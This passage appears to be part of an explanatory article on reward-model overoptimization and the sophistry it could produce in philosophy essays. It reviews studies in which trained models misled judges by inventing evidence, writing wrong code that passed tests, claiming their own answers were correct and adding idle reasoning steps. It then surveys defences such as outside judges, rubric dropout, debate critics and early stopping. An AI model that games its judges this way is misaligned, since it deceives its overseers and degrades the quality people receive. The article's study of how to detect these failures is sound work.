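Before training, the model's errors were often easy to spot, for instance when it started by defending one answer and ended with the other. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, invented more convincing evidence and made subtler mistakes about causes. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the three to five tests that people wrote for them.

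Later work casts doubt on part of this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design.

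Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy and reward rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but which model is used also seems to matter. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming task.

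The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about what happens when neither the writer nor the reward model has access to the facts that settle a question. Philosophy is somewhere between the two set-ups, because the judge is given the whole argument, which the faulty reward model was not, but has no story to check the premises against.

### Signs of sophistry in philosophy

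None of these projects trained a model on philosophy essays, so the effects on philosophy are mostly predictions. The table lists four effects that seem likely, with invented examples from an essay arguing against a duty to vote.

| Sign | Example | Status in philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Token objection | "Some say that voting is fun. But many people don't enjoy it." | Predicted |
| Display of charity | "I will now state this powerful view in its strongest form," followed by a weak version | Predicted |
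| Distinction that does no work | A paragraph separating "voting" from "casting a vote", which the essay never uses again | Predicted as a result of training, but something similar observed without it |
| False balance | "Both sides make important points," after the essay has refuted one of them | Predicted |

The evidence for token objections comes from medicine and science, where Mahmoud and colleagues collected about 53,000 cases of a judge wrongly crediting an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 29%, the judge accepted something on roughly the right topic. A judge that makes these errors would accept the objection about fun if the criterion asked for a strong objection and a reply.

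If a judge believes what a text says about itself, an essay can exploit it with a display of charity, such as calling its own summary fair. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar exploit, in which answers earned high marks by claiming to be correct. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to impress a rubric judge.

The most direct evidence from philosophy concerns idle distinctions, which make no difference to the argument. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models proposed an analysis of a concept, then repeatedly looked for counterexamples and repaired the analysis. The analyses became longer and less natural, and their parts began to loop. The models weren't being trained against a grader, so this wasn't overoptimization, but a judge that rewards every added qualification would encourage it. *Reward Hacking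 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training can also produce something close to idle distinctions, namely reasoning steps that look sound but have no connection with the final answer.

False balance is the least certain prediction. It seems likely if a rubric awards points for each consideration an essay mentions, because an essay loses no points for mentioning one more. But the small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on moral dilemmas seemed to drift toward false confidence instead. Which way a model drifts probably depends on the rubric and the judge.

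An instructor can test for most of these by deleting the suspicious passage. If no later step uses the distinction, the argument didn't need it. If the essay is just as convincing without the objection, the objection was probably too weak to include. The test can also flag useful passages, because a good essay may explain something that its argument doesn't strictly need.

People can also write text that is deliberately designed to trick a model judge, so an instructor shouldn't let one set marks unsupervised.

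### Checking with outside judges and experts

A second judge that plays no part in training is the best-supported way to detect overoptimization. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, overoptimization did not show in the training judge's score. Running a strong judge on every answer is expensive. Yang and colleagues' second judge cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so they used it only once every 20 steps.

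Training with the stronger judge also helps, if the developer can afford it. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality, rated without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

An outside judge can miss sophistry if it shares the training judge's weaknesses, such as scoring confident prose too highly. If the developer uses the outside judge too often, the writing also becomes optimized against it. For example, saving 30 versions of a model and releasing the one the outside judge scores highest is another case of picking the best of many. The developer should keep one more judge, or a group of philosophers, for the final check.

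Experts who spot-check essays can notice faults that nobody put in the rubric. Suppose 10% of a model's essays contain a token objection. An expert who reads 20 essays has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. If she recognizes only half of the token objections she reads, her chance of catching at least one is 64%. But Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check examples can be misled too. The evaluators in their study had only minutes, and no experiment has shown how often philosophers with enough time would catch sophistry in essays by a model trained against a rubric.

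### Changing the rubric and penalizing empty content

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Yang and colleagues tried removing a random subset of the criteria at each step, a method they call rubric dropout. They still graded all answers to a given question on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable. Removing about half of the criteria raised the outside judge's average score for the larger Qwen model late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine.

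Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them one by one, because when only one is removed, a similar one can still reward the same trick. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suspect that this concentrated the optimization on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

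Developers can also repair a rubric's flaws before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes, and could combine this with dropout. Or they can collect new judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curves, under simplifying assumptions, that this should raise the final score by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but they did not test it.

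The results on incomplete rubrics suggest adding penalties for empty content, such as an objection that nobody holds. This is difficult because it is much easier to list everything an essay should contain than every way it can go wrong. *OPD Before RL* takes the more general approach of making the judge quote the text that satisfies each content criterion. Marks fell when a judge regraded the answers under this rule. The rule would catch an essay that claims to discuss an objection but never does, though it would miss the objection about fun, because the judge could easily quote it.

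Penalizing only length seems less promising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. If a model can no longer gain marks by writing more, training may instead exploit another weakness in the judge.

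### Adding an opposing critic

Philosophers expose bad arguments by letting someone attack them, and developers can add the same step to training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged the solutions. In one version, the judge was given only the solution. In the other, it was also given a short critique of the solution. The same Gemini model wrote the critique and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

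Without the critic, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy near its peak. It raised that peak only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues capped them at between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critic often quibbled about ambiguous wording, and late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was correct. Showing the judge two rival solutions instead of a critique gave worse results, so comparing essays in pairs may not prevent sophistry.

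Nobody has shown that the method works for philosophy, where a critic can question almost any premise and a weak judge may fail to identify which doubts matter. A 150-word cap would also rule out many good objections, though LMCA's critiques include some that are shorter.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes a little closer to philosophy. Two model judges assessed disputed claims about Covid and the climate. The judges' accuracy dropped sharply when a single adviser argued confidently for the wrong answer. It was steadier with two advisers on opposite sides, but it also improved less than with a single adviser who was right. The claims still had factual answers, and because the study tested advice to a judge, it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained against that judge.

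### Stopping early

If quality rises before it falls, a developer can stop training at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, stopping at step 240 would have avoided the whole decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for finding the peak without an answer key or an outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when it can't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria, and when it stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In four experiments, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with outside judges' marks and peaked within 100 training steps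 of them.

But those outside judges were using the rubric too. With the stronger training judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, although judges without a rubric preferred the model's answers from before training. A developer can use the signal to detect when a model has stopped getting better at satisfying a rubric for philosophy essays. To find out whether the essays are getting worse, philosophers would have to compare essays from several stages of training without seeing the rubric or knowing which came first.
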